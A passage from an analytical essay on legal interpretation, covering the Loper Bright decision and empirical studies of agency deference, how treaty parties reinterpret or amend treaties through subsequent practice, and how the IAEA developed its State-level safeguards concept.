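Justice Kagan, joined by two colleagues, began with examples of laws to which, in her view, Congress had not given a single best meaning. The Food and Drug Administration regulates proteins, so someone has to decide how long or specific a chain of amino acids must be to count as one. Wildlife officials must protect "distinct" populations of endangered species, and had to decide whether Washington State's grey squirrels were distinct because they live apart from other grey squirrels, even though their genes are much the same. Congress also ordered officials to restore "the natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon, so they had to decide how many sightseeing flights to allow. Kagan thought Congress would rather leave such choices to an agency that knows the subject, has run the programme for years and answers to an elected president. Roberts had written that courts, not agencies,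 have special competence in resolving ambiguities, a claim she called "malarkey" when applied to questions like these.

On section 706, Kagan argued that a judge who decides whether an agency's reading is reasonable has also decided a question of law. The section requires neither deference nor de novo review. I think her evidence about what Congress wanted is stronger than either side's argument from the text of section 706. Congress passed or renewed hundreds of statutes after 1984, knowing about *Chevron*, and she could find only two that opted out of it.

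 Roberts's answer was that the doctrine had changed too often for anyone, Congress included, to rely on it.

The two sides also disagreed about predictability. Roberts complained that judges could not agree on what counts as ambiguous. Kagan replied that courts handle ambiguity every day in contract and criminal law, and that judges would now argue about how much respect an agency deserves. She cited research by Kent Barnett, Christina Boyd and Christopher Walker in which judges of different politics agreed more often when they used *Chevron*. Roberts answered that judges who reach a step that favours the agency will tend to agree that the agency wins.

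Kagan also warned that the protection for past decisions does not cover agency readings that nobody had yet challenged. She expected courts to take over, among other matters, the rules that will constrain AI development.

### Whether the power disappeared or moved

If Roberts is right that every statute has a best reading, *Loper Bright* stopped agencies from making law and calling it interpretation, and courts merely find what Congress enacted. Roberts's view is close to Dworkin's view of hard cases. Kagan's is closer to Hart's view that legal materials sometimes don't settle a question, so whoever decides it must choose.

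In cases like Chevron, Loper Bright moved lawmaking power from the agency to the court. The phrase "stationary source" contains no flexible word, such as "reasonable", that would signal a delegation, and Justice Stevens found no sign that Congress had considered whether to treat a whole plant as one source. A competent lawyer who knew the full history could defend reading the phrase to mean either a plant or a single furnace. A court that had to choose today would call its choice the best reading, but it would be settling a question that Congress had left open.

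An interpretation has also become harder to override. The EPA could switch its reading from furnaces to whole plants within 14 months because a new president wanted it to. Once a court has declared one reading the best, a new administration can't adopt the other, and opponents must persuade a higher court or get a bill through Congress. The FCC's position on whether broadband providers must treat all internet traffic alike changed repeatedly with the party in power. In January 2025 a federal appeals court set aside the latest version, based on its own reading of the statute. Under *Brand X*, a later commission might have been able to adopt a different reading. The change may appeal more to people who want stable rules than to those who want elections to affect regulation.

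Agencies keep some interpretive power after *Loper Bright*. Courts must still respect real delegations, although they now decide whether a delegation exists. Agencies also still give the first reading of almost every regulatory statute, and that reading stands if nobody sues. But old readings have become slightly easier to challenge. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* (Bressman and Stack, 2025) points to *Corner Post*, a decision from the same term that lets a business challenge a regulation within six years of being harmed by it, however old the regulation is. A new company can therefore contest a reading that everyone else accepted decades ago.

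### How agencies have fared in court

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm 2026) gives the fullest count so far. It covers 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright* in which judges seriously engaged with the new framework. The courts accepted the agency's reading of the statute in 52 of them, or 57 percent, though they struck down a few of the rules concerned for other reasons. For comparison, the paper cites a 2017 study by Barnett and Walker, which found that agencies won 77.4 percent of the time under *Chevron* and 56 percent under *Skidmore*. Other studies of the *Chevron* years also found rates above 70 percent.

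| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency's reading accepted |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision under *Chevron* controlled | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| The text was unambiguous | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 (89%) |
| The court chose the best reading, using *Skidmore* factors | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| The court chose the best reading without them | 34 | 19 (56%) |
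| All cases | 91 | 52 (57%) |

(Their report gives 19 percent for the second row, but four out of nineteen is 21 percent.)

Goodwin and Holm wrote for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that supports strong regulation, and they offer the figures partly as advice to litigants. For instance, they suggest that agencies should try to persuade courts that a text is ambiguous, because agencies do so badly when courts find it clear. The figures don't really support this advice, because a judge who is convinced that the agency is wrong will often say that the text is clear. The finding of clarity may therefore be a result of the agency's losing rather than a cause of it. Similarly, a judge who finds that Congress gave the agency a choice is already close to upholding what it chose.

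The case counts are also small. If the 91 cases were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 47 and 67 percent. That whole range is below the *Chevron* figures, but the drop could be modest or large. The *Skidmore* row has only 15 cases, which gives a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way, so the paper's conclusion that *Skidmore* makes little difference is premature.

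*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) covers the first six months after the ruling. It draws on 111 federal appeals decisions and 121 trial-court decisions that discussed the ruling in substance, along with a smaller number from state courts and the Supreme Court. Lower federal courts struck down new agency rules almost 84 percent of the time, but upheld other agency actions, such as orders in individual cases, more than 60 percent of the time. Craig thinks many of the rules would have been vulnerable anyway.

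Agencies' overall success rate is hard to interpret because they win cases about new rules and cases about other actions at different rates, so the total depends on the mix of cases. If agencies won 16 percent of cases about new rules and 60 percent of the rest, they would win 38 percent overall when half the cases concerned new rules, and about 56 percent when only a tenth did. A change in the mix of cases could therefore be mistaken for a change in how judges treat agencies.

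Edward Stiglitz's *Deference Realities* (2026) covers a much longer period. He used language models, trained on cases that legal experts had labelled by hand, to search about 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts since 1875 for disputes over agencies' readings of statutes. He then compared how well agencies did in three periods: before 1937, when courts supposedly decided for themselves; from 1937 to 1984, when they deferred some of the time; and under *Chevron*. He found no consistent link between the official doctrine and the agencies' success, and *Chevron* in particular made no substantial difference to the trend.

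Stiglitz suggests two reasons. First, courts are too busy to work through most regulatory disputes from scratch, so they tend to go along with the agency whatever the doctrine. Second, in the few cases judges care about, any doctrine is loose enough to let them reach the result they want. Under *Chevron*, they could do this by declaring the statute clear at the first step.

If he is right, *Loper Bright* may matter less than either side expected. But his comparison covers earlier changes, all of which increased deference or were meant to, so it can't directly show what happens when the Supreme Court removes deference. The judges appointed in each period also differed in more than the doctrine they applied.

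Bressman and Stack tested a different claim, Roberts's assertion that *Chevron* let agencies change course as much as they liked, leaving people in "an eternal fog of uncertainty". They checked whether agencies later reversed regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld at *Chevron*'s second step between 2004 and 2024. Agencies often amended these regulations, but mostly to correct errors, clarify wording or deal with new facts. Reversals such as the FCC's were important but rare.

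The study covers only regulations that survived a challenge in one court. Agencies might have been quicker to abandon readings that no court had examined. Even so, the result weakens Roberts's argument about stability and narrows the practical difference between Chevron and Loper Bright, because agencies seldom used their legal power to switch readings after winning in court.

### Why success rates can mislead

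Agencies and their opponents both adjust to what they expect courts to do. Suppose that under *Chevron* an agency adopts a bold reading of a statute, which has a 70 percent chance of being upheld as permissible but only a 30 percent chance of being judged the best reading. After *Loper Bright*, it switches to a cautious reading with a 70 percent chance of being judged the best. The agency wins 70 percent of its cases before and after, so counting wins would show no effect, even though the businesses it regulates are now subject to a different rule.

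Challengers adjust as well. Suppose a lawsuit costs $1 million and winning it is worth $4 million, so that it makes sense to sue only if the chance of winning is above 25 percent. Three regulations are open to challenge:

| Regulation | Challenger's chance under deference | Challenger's chance without deference |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 20% |
| Second | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 60% | 70% |

Under deference, only the third regulation is worth challenging, and the agency can expect to win 40 percent of the time. Without deference, the second is worth challenging too. The agency can then expect to win 70 percent of the time on the second and 30 percent on the third, an average of 50 percent. The agency wins a larger share of its cases even though every regulation has become easier to overturn.

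Stiglitz treats this as the most serious obstacle to learning anything from success rates, and deals with it by calculating the results under best-case and worst-case assumptions. The problem affects the early figures on *Loper Bright* less, because agencies wrote most of the rules in those cases while *Chevron* was still in force and could not go back and make them more cautious. Challengers, however, could choose their targets in light of the ruling at once. If agencies now write safer rules, their success rate may recover over the next few years even if the ruling has permanently reduced what they attempt. To detect that reduction, researchers would have to compare the regulations themselves, including those that nobody challenges in court and those that agencies decide not to write.

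## How treaty parties change a treaty by applying it

Congress or a court can correct an American agency that misreads a statute, but the states that make a treaty have no legislature above them and often no court they must obey. They usually interpret the treaty themselves, and they can also agree to change it. So when they all start to apply it in a new way, it can be hard to tell whether they are interpreting or changing it.

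The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out the general rules for how states make, interpret and end treaties. It was drafted by the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. The Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) are the most detailed guide to how later conduct affects a treaty's meaning. They are not binding, but the General Assembly welcomed their adoption in December 2018.

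### The place of later conduct in Article 31

Under Article 31(1) of the Convention, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith and give its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and anything all the parties agreed when they concluded the treaty. Article 31(3) then adds material from outside the original bargain. The interpreter must also take into account:

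- (a) any later agreement between the parties about how to interpret or apply the treaty;
- (b) any later practice in applying the treaty that establishes the parties' agreement about its meaning;
- (c) other rules of international law that are relevant and apply between the parties.

Article 32 lets an interpreter use supplementary means, such as the negotiating records, to confirm a reading, or to choose one if Article 31 leaves the meaning obscure or leads to an absurd result.

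If the two states whose treaty limits "a training run" to 10^26 operations exchange letters agreeing that all training of one model counts as one run, they have made a subsequent agreement under paragraph 3(a). If instead each state publishes a yearly list of its training jobs, measures each job separately against the limit, and reads the other's list without complaint, their conduct may be subsequent practice under paragraph 3(b). If only one state counts this way, its conduct is at most a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32, and an interpreter may ignore it.

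The International Law Commission calls subsequent agreements and subsequent practice "authentic means of interpretation", because they are evidence of what the parties understand the treaty to mean. It avoided the phrase "authentic interpretation", which many lawyers take to mean a binding interpretation. The parties' shared reading carries a lot of weight, but an interpreter considers it alongside the text, context and purpose, and none of these automatically overrides the others. The parties can also make their shared reading binding.

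### Whose conduct counts

Under the Commission's conclusion 5, subsequent practice can consist of anything a party does in applying the treaty, whether through its government, its parliament or its courts. Failing to act can also count. Private conduct counts only if the state has given the private body some public authority, although it may help show what the states themselves accept.

Iran and the United States set up a tribunal in 1981 to settle their mutual claims. Iran's central bank had negotiated settlements with American banks, and the tribunal had to decide whether these settlements showed how both countries understood their agreement. It held that the central bank's conduct counted as Iran's, but that the American banks were not part of the United States government. The settlements therefore showed the practice of only one party.

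Lower officials, such as customs officers and tax inspectors, do much of the work of applying treaties. The International Law Commission accepts that their conduct can count as relevant practice in interpreting a treaty if it is unequivocal, and if their government can be expected to know about it and has not contradicted it within a reasonable time. French tax officials did not collect tax on the pensions of retired UNESCO staff living in France. An arbitral tribunal accepted in 2003 that this could in principle be relevant practice, but the French government had said the pensions were taxable, and the tribunal treated the government's statements as decisive.

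The conduct must also reflect a view of what the treaty means. States often act in the same way for other reasons, such as politeness or convenience. An 1864 convention on wounded soldiers required ambulances to display a red cross. During its war with Russia in 1877–78, the Ottoman Empire announced that it would use a red crescent instead, because the cross offended Muslim soldiers. The other parties accepted this for the duration of the war. The Commission treats their acceptance as a temporary exception, not a new reading of "red cross", because the general obligation did not change.

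The weight of a practice depends on how clear and specific it is, and on whether and how the parties repeat it. The Commission adds that repetition may need to be more than "technical or unmindful" to matter much. A single act can be enough if it establishes that the parties agree.

### What the parties must know, and when silence counts

Two states can behave in the same way for years without agreeing on anything. Conclusion 10 therefore requires a common understanding of the treaty's meaning that the parties "are aware of and accept".

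The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, had applied a similar test in 1999, when Botswana and Namibia both claimed a small island in the Chobe River. An 1890 treaty put the boundary in the river's main channel but did not make clear on which side of the island the main channel lay. Masubia people from the Namibian side had used the island for many years, and Namibia argued that this settled the matter. The Court said that their use could count only if the authorities on the Namibian side had linked it to a belief about where the treaty put the boundary, and if the authorities on the other side had known this and accepted it. The Court found that neither condition was met and awarded the island to Botswana.

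Under conclusion 10, a state's silence may amount to acceptance of a reading "when the circumstances call for some reaction". The classic example is the ICJ's 1962 judgment on the temple of Preah Vihear, on the border between Cambodia and Thailand. A 1904 treaty between Siam (now Thailand) and France, which then ruled Cambodia, put the border along the watershed. French officers later drew a map that placed the temple in Cambodia, and Siam received copies without objecting. In 1930 a Siamese prince visited the temple, and a French official received him there under the French flag. The Court thought this called for a reaction, and Siam gave none. It awarded the temple to Cambodia without deciding whether the line on the map followed the watershed.

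In the Temple of Preah Vihear case, Siam could have reacted because it had the map and its prince could see the French flag. A state that doesn't know how others are applying a treaty has nothing to react to. Silent amendment, in which the parties haven't noticed the change, therefore seems to fall outside Article 31(3), even if it has completely changed the rule that binds them.

The practice of junior officials may count as their government's own if the government could be expected to know about it, even if it did not. But that practice could establish an agreement with the other parties only if the government was aware of a common understanding with them.

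If the parties openly take conflicting positions, they have no agreement while the conflict lasts. But parties can apply a treaty differently without disagreeing about it. If one state in the training example counts jobs and the other counts models, they may be in dispute, or they may both believe that the text lets each state choose.

### Interpreting or amending

Under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention, the parties to a treaty can amend it by agreement. The agreement doesn't have to take the same form as the treaty, unless the treaty sets a procedure for amendment. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the ICJ accepted that an understanding between the foreign ministers of Argentina and Uruguay could have released Uruguay from a procedure in their treaty if Uruguay had complied with the understanding. Lawyers disagree about whether the parties' conduct alone can change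 a treaty.

The Commission originally proposed, in its draft article 38, that the parties could modify a treaty through practice that established their agreement to do so. At the Vienna conference in 1968, states voted 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions, to delete the article.

Georg Nolte, who led the Commission's later work on the subject, sets out the delegates' arguments in *Second report on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2014). Supporters said that international law is less formal than national law and that tribunals had already recognised such changes. Five years earlier, for example, arbitrators had found that American airlines' flights to destinations that an agreement with France did not cover had in effect modified the agreement. Supporters also thought that some changes go too far to count as interpretation. They argued that nobody has broken a promise if all the parties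 want to apply a treaty differently from its original meaning.

Opponents replied that states should use the amendment procedure if they want an amendment. They feared that informal changes would make treaties unstable and give states an excuse to break them. Spain and the United States worried that minor officials might change a treaty without the knowledge of the people in charge. Several delegations, including those of Japan and France, raised the problem of national constitutions.

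In many countries the government negotiates a treaty but the parliament must approve it before it takes effect. If governments can then modify the treaty through practice, they can make changes their parliaments never approved and might have refused. Sir Humphrey Waldock, who had led the drafting, told the conference that this had never caused a constitutional problem, because such changes did not normally touch the basis of a treaty and parliaments had not objected. This is only partly reassuring, since parliaments may not have been told about the changes.

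After the conference, most scholars concluded that states had left the question out of the Convention, and that customary law still allowed modification by practice. International courts have been more cautious. The ICJ has said it can't wholly rule out such modification, but has never clearly found that it happened. The World Trade Organization's appeals body rejects modification by practice because WTO rules forbid rulings that add to or reduce members' obligations.

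The European Court of Human Rights went furthest, in a 2010 case about two Iraqi men whom British forces had handed over to Iraq, where they faced the death penalty. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights expressly allowed execution after a court sentence. But by then all but two member states had signed a protocol abolishing the death penalty in all circumstances, and states were consistently observing a moratorium. The Court thought this strongly suggested that the parties had amended Article 2. However, it is hard to say that the two states that had not signed had agreed to an amendment, unless they observed the moratorium with that intention. The others had put their commitment in writing, so this was far from a change through conduct alone.

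Nolte concluded in 2014 that agreed practice might produce "certain limited modifications" to a treaty if nothing in the treaty indicated otherwise. The Commission's final text was slightly more cautious. Under conclusion 7, the possibility of modifying a treaty through practice "has not been generally recognized", and parties who apply a treaty are presumed to mean to interpret it, not to amend it.

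This presumption also lets governments stretch a treaty's meaning, because courts that are reluctant to find an amendment accept very broad interpretations instead. For example, the 1944 convention on civil aviation does not appear to require charter flights to get permission to land on the way to their destination. States have long required it, and lawyers now generally accept that the convention requires it too. Diplomats' cars are immune from "search, requisition, attachment or execution", yet police in many countries tow them when they block traffic, and this has become an accepted limit on the immunity. The International Law Commission observes that the parties' agreed interpretation may even go beyond the ordinary meaning of the words.

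The presumption therefore protects parliaments less than it seems to. If a court calls the change an interpretation rather than an amendment, there is usually no procedure to follow, so nobody can ask whether the government complied with it.

In 1999 the NATO governments adopted a new strategic concept that provided for crisis operations outside the alliance's traditional task of collective defence. A left-wing group in the German parliament complained that this changed the NATO treaty and so needed parliament's consent. Germany's Constitutional Court disagreed in 2001, holding that the governments had developed the treaty without amending it. The Court accepted that a government could go too far in developing a treaty, but it did not think the German government had.

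### Abstentions in the Security Council

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires nine votes for the Security Council's decisions on matters of substance, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". From the early years of the United Nations, the Council treated resolutions as adopted even when a permanent member had abstained, although an abstention is not obviously a concurring vote.

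The ICJ considered the practice in 1971. The Security Council had asked it about the legal consequences of South Africa continuing to govern Namibia after the United Nations had ended its right to do so. South Africa argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained in the vote. The Court rejected the argument. It pointed out that a permanent member could block a resolution by voting against it, and that the Council's members, especially the permanent ones, had consistently treated voluntary abstention as no bar to a resolution. UN members had generally accepted this practice.

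The Court described this as interpretation. Some scholars think it was really a modification of the Charter, because they don't think "concurring" can cover an abstention. The opposing view is that a member who could have blocked a resolution and chose not to has concurred in a weak sense. The history of the clause supports this reading. When the UN's members amended Article 27 in 1965 to raise the required number of votes from seven to nine, they knew about the practice and left the word "concurring" unchanged.

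In practice, the permanent members gained a third option. A government that disliked a resolution but did not want to be seen blocking it could abstain and let it pass. The change was also unusually visible because the Council generally votes in public and publishes the result. Nolte warns against generalising from the case, because the Charter sets up an organisation, and an organisation's practice may have a special role in interpreting its founding treaty.

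### Tourists on the San Juan River

An 1858 treaty gave Nicaragua the San Juan River, which runs along part of its border with Costa Rica, and gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua argued that this meant "with articles of trade", and that Costa Rican boats could therefore carry goods but not tourists. It added that even if the phrase meant "for the purposes of commerce", people in 1858 would have understood commerce as trade in goods.

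In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009), the ICJ held that the phrase did mean "for the purposes of commerce", and that commerce now includes carrying paying passengers. "Comercio" was a generic word in a treaty meant to last a very long time, so the parties must have known that its meaning was likely to change. The Court therefore presumed that they had intended the right to change with it. On this reasoning, the 1858 agreement covered carrying tourists in 2009 without any amendment.

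Judge Leonid Skotnikov reached the same result for a different reason. He doubted that the parties had intended "comercio" to evolve. But Costa Rican operators had carried tourists on the river for at least ten years, and Nicaragua had allowed the trips and never protested. To him, this suggested that the two countries had come to agree on what the treaty meant.

The majority's reasoning and Skotnikov's lead to the same rule for boats but give the parties different amounts of control. Nicaragua could have prevented the new reading under Skotnikov's reasoning by objecting in time. An objection would have made little difference under the majority's, because the parties had already agreed in 1858 to accept whatever "comercio" came to mean, and the Court had the authority to decide what that was.

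The Court also remarked that subsequent practice can lead to "a departure from the original intent on the basis of a tacit agreement". The International Law Commission found it unclear whether the Court meant that practice can amend a treaty, or only that the parties' original intention does not always settle what a treaty means. The Court did not need to explain the remark because it did not rely on practice to decide the case.

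### Whaling resolutions without Japan's support

The 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan used this exception to run a large research programme in the Southern Ocean after the International Whaling Commission, in which all the parties sit, had banned commercial whaling. Australia took Japan to the ICJ, and New Zealand intervened.

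Australia and New Zealand relied partly on Whaling Commission resolutions, some of which urged governments to allow lethal research only when scientists could not get the information another way. If these resolutions expressed the parties' agreement about what the research exception meant, Japan's programme would be much harder to defend.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the Court held that many of the resolutions were neither a subsequent agreement nor practice that established one, because they had passed without the support of all the parties and in particular without Japan's. The resolutions that the parties had adopted by consensus asked governments to consider whether non-lethal methods were feasible, but did not forbid lethal methods when others were available.

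Australia still won the case. The Court examined the programme's design and found that Japan had not justified the number of whales it planned to kill by reference to its scientific aims, so the permits were not "for purposes of scientific research".

The judgment shows how much requiring unanimity protects a dissenting state. A large majority of the Whaling Commission can pass a resolution every year without binding Japan to its interpretation of the treaty. But wording that every state can accept is often too weak to settle the dispute. The majority's resolutions still mattered, because the Court thought Japan had a duty to cooperate with the Commission and so should give due regard to its recommendations.

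### The NAFTA ministers' note

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1992 let foreign investors bring claims against Canada, Mexico and the United States before arbitration tribunals. Article 1105 entitled investors to "treatment in accordance with international law, including fair and equitable treatment". The agreement also set up a Free Trade Commission of cabinet-level representatives from the three governments. Article 1131(2) made the Commission's interpretations binding on the tribunals.

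Pope & Talbot, an American timber company with sawmills in British Columbia, brought a claim over Canada's lumber export quotas. In April 2001 the tribunal held that Article 1105 required fairness beyond the minimum that foreigners are already owed under customary international law. It found that Canadian officials had breached this requirement in their treatment of the company during a review of its quota.

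On 31 July, before the tribunal had decided on damages, the Free Trade Commission issued a note of interpretation. It stated that Article 1105 referred to the customary minimum standard and that "fair and equitable treatment" required nothing beyond that standard. Canada, which had just lost on this point, was one of the three governments that agreed to the note.

The tribunal responded in May 2002 that, if it had to decide, it would call the note an amendment rather than an interpretation. It found that it did not have to decide, because the officials' behaviour breached even the lower standard, and it awarded the company about $460,000.

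The tribunal's view has some merit. The word "customary" does not appear in Article 1105, and international law includes treaties as well as custom. The three governments also issued the note in the middle of a case, and one of them was the defendant. But lawyers had already disagreed about whether "fair and equitable treatment" meant more than the customary minimum, so the note's reading was at least defensible. The governments had also written the agreement and given themselves an express power to interpret it. Later tribunals treated the note as binding, and one of them, in *Methanex v. United States* (2005), doubted that the parties to a treaty need a formal amendment to make even a far-reaching change when they all agree on it.

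Whether the note was an interpretation or an amendment mattered to the three legislatures, because NAFTA required each country to approve an amendment under its own legal procedures, whereas the ministers could issue an interpretation by themselves. It mattered much less to investors, who had to argue their cases under the customary standard from August 2001 either way.

The note is close to what John Manning feared from American agencies, because the three governments that had drafted a vague promise later announced what it meant while somebody was relying on it. But they did so openly, and all three had to agree.

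### Washington rereads the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of systems based at sea, in the air or in space, and of mobile systems on land. Both countries treated the ban as covering any technology.

In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme that included lasers and other weapons in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test systems that used new physical principles, wherever they were based.

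Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that Article V covered only interceptor missiles, launchers and radars, because the treaty defined an ABM system as one "currently consisting of" those devices. A separate agreed statement called for the parties to discuss limits on systems based on "other physical principles" if anyone created them. He reasoned that this statement would have been unnecessary if Article V had already banned such systems in space.

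Defenders of the older, narrower reading of the treaty replied that the word "currently" showed that the list was illustrative. The agreed statement still served a purpose on this reading, because it dealt with new technology in the fixed, land-based systems that the treaty permitted. The Nixon administration had also explained the treaty to the Senate this way in 1972.

Whichever side had the better textual argument, the United States could not change the treaty's meaning by announcing a new one. The United States has never joined the Vienna Convention, but Articles 31 and 32 also bind states as customary law. Paragraphs 3(a) and 3(b) of Article 31 apply only when the parties agree on an interpretation, and the Soviet Union rejected the broad reading. The new American position was at most the view of one party, and an interpreter would have had to weigh it against thirteen years of contrary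 statements by American officials.

A state can still act on a reading that has no legal effect on the other party. If the United States had tested lasers in space, the rule would have been looser in practice, and the Soviet Union could have protested, done the same or left the treaty. The Soviet Union could object early because McFarlane had announced the new reading on television. Objecting would have been much harder if the reading had been in a classified memorandum to American engineers about which tests were lawful.

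The more effective resistance came from Congress and America's allies. Within days Secretary of State George Shultz said the programme would keep to the narrow reading for the time being, although the administration considered the broad one legally justified. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and the Senate's debates and concluded that the administration was wrong. In 1987 Congress restricted funding to keep tests within the narrow reading. When the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles the next year, it added a condition that the United States would interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time of approval. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993.

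## International bodies that interpret the treaties they administer

Many treaties set up a permanent body to run them. Its staff apply the treaty daily, while the governments that signed it may discuss its meaning once or twice a year. The staff must decide what the treaty requires in order to do their job, although they did not make it and have no power to change it.

### What a body's reading counts for

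The International Law Commission dealt with such bodies in two of its 2018 conclusions. Conclusion 12 concerns treaties that create an international organisation, such as the UN Charter. How an organisation applies its founding treaty may help to interpret that treaty, and may also show that the member states agree on a reading. As in the whaling case, a majority vote does not by itself show such agreement. In 1993 the World Health Organization's assembly resolved, over some members' opposition, to ask the ICJ whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. The Court declined to answer in 1996, holding among other things that this resolution could not establish an agreement among the members that their organisation had power over the question.

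Conclusion 13 covers committees of independent experts that a treaty sets up outside any organisation, such as the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. The experts' view may lead the parties to agree on a reading, but the Commission says that a party's silence "shall not be presumed" to mean that it accepts the experts' reading. Governments can't be expected to answer every pronouncement, especially one that concerns another state. In a 2008 draft, the Human Rights Committee proposed that states' acquiescence in its decisions could count as subsequent practice, but it dropped the idea after governments objected.

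The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, fits neither of these conclusions. Its inspectors are an organisation's staff, not an expert committee of this kind. They work under a safeguards agreement between the Agency and each state, which is separate from the Agency's founding treaty. The Agency is a party to the safeguards agreement but not to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges most states to sign one.

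### From declared facilities to whole states

States without nuclear weapons that join the NPT must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. All these agreements follow a model text that a committee of the IAEA's Board of Governors negotiated in 1970 and 1971. The model text's second paragraph gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities.

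For about twenty years, inspectors mainly checked what a state had declared. The government reported how much uranium and plutonium it had and where, and inspectors went there to compare the material with the records. In the late 1980s the Agency wrote criteria that set how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of facility.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. Noah Mayhew (2020), in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, cites an estimate that Iraq could have had a bomb by autumn 1993. The Agency then changed its method in several steps:

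1. Between 1991 and 1993, the Board asked the Agency to verify that declarations by states such as South Africa and North Korea were complete as well as correct. In February 1992 it reaffirmed that existing agreements already allowed this.
2. In 1995 the Agency's staff, known as the Secretariat, separated the new measures it could use at once, such as environmental sampling and satellite images, from those that needed new legal authority. The second group became the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.
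3. In 2001 the Agency began to write individual inspection plans for states that had both agreements in force and showed no sign of undeclared material. If it was confident that a state had no secret plant for extracting plutonium, it could inspect a power reactor once a year instead of four times.
4. In 2005 the Secretariat introduced the term "State-level concept" to the Board for the general idea of looking at a state's nuclear activities as a whole. It said it would extend the idea to every state with a comprehensive agreement.

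The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) explains how the Agency writes a safeguards plan for a state. Analysts work out every technically plausible path by which the state could obtain material for a bomb. If the state has only a reactor, for example, it could divert spent fuel and extract the plutonium at a secret plant. One objective would then be to detect signs of such a plant, so inspectors might take environmental samples at research institutes or study what the state's scientists are working on. The analysts rank the paths and objectives by importance. They also consider six "State-specific factors", including how well the state cooperates and the Agency's experience there.

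As the Agency developed this method, it changed where inspectors went, how often they went and what other information it considered, but the safeguards agreements and additional protocols stayed the same. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) states that the concept will create no new rights or obligations, "nor any modification in the interpretation" of existing ones. Any changes in the frequency or intensity of inspections would stay within the flexibility the agreements already gave the Agency.

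Changing the agreements themselves has been much slower. In 2005 the Board revised a protocol that had suspended most checks in states with very little nuclear material, but each state with the old version had to accept the new one separately. Twenty years later, 13 states still had not done so, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). By the end of 2019, the Agency had written State-level plans for 131 states without changing any of their agreements.

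### What the Board took note of

The 35-member Board of Governors approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in 1997. It handled the State-level concept differently, taking note of a framework for the individual plans in 2002 and asking the Director General, who heads the Secretariat, to proceed with them. It took note of the Director General's report on the concept in September 2013. A year later it took note of the clarifications in the supplementary document and of his intention to keep it informed.

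Specialists disagree about what "taking note" means. Mayhew writes that people at the IAEA usually understand it as approval. Laura Rockwood, in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2014), calls it a neutral acknowledgement that the Board has received information, though her footnote on this point cites an IAEA web page whose title refers to the Board's "Approval" of the 2002 framework. Both writers defend the State-level concept, so neither seems to have chosen a definition to suit an argument against it. The ambiguity is convenient at first because the Secretariat can go ahead and a doubtful government doesn't have to vote for anything, but it becomes a problem if that government later says it never agreed.

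### Why governments objected in 2012

No government seriously challenged the concept until June 2012, seven years after the Secretariat had introduced the term. Mayhew interviewed former officials and diplomats to find out why. The Agency's annual safeguards reports had described the work in general terms, and the one presented that June gave more operational detail. A 2010 speech by the head of the safeguards department had also made a gradual development sound like a new policy. Few diplomats could have noticed earlier, because the annual report is long and restricted, and a small embassy in Vienna may have one person covering many subjects. The Agency's plan for each country is also internal. Even that country's government doesn't see it, although the Agency consults the government about inspections on its territory.

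The reasoning behind conclusion 13 suggests that governments did not accept the concept merely by staying silent for seven years, since a few paragraphs in a long technical report don't obviously call for a reply. But Rockwood points out that from 2006 the General Conference, in which all IAEA members sit, passed resolutions urging the Secretariat to use State-level approaches, though governments may not have understood the details of what they were encouraging.

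Politics also played a part. In 2011 the Board had found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement, largely on the basis of American intelligence. Mark Hibbs adds in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* (2014) that President Putin told his ambassadors in July 2012 to defend Russia's interests more vigorously. Russian diplomats in Vienna knew that former staff of American government laboratories and agencies had done much to shape the new system.

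Russia accused the Secretariat of making decisions "behind closed doors", and several states asked what authority it had to apply the concept without approval from the Board or the General Conference. They worried that the six factors would let officials make political judgements, for instance about whether a government was cooperative. Some suspected that the Agency would use the concept to get Additional Protocol access in states that had not signed the protocol. The legal blog Arms Control Law published many of the same concerns, and its *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013) welcomed many states' opposition to mentioning the concept in that year's safeguards resolution.

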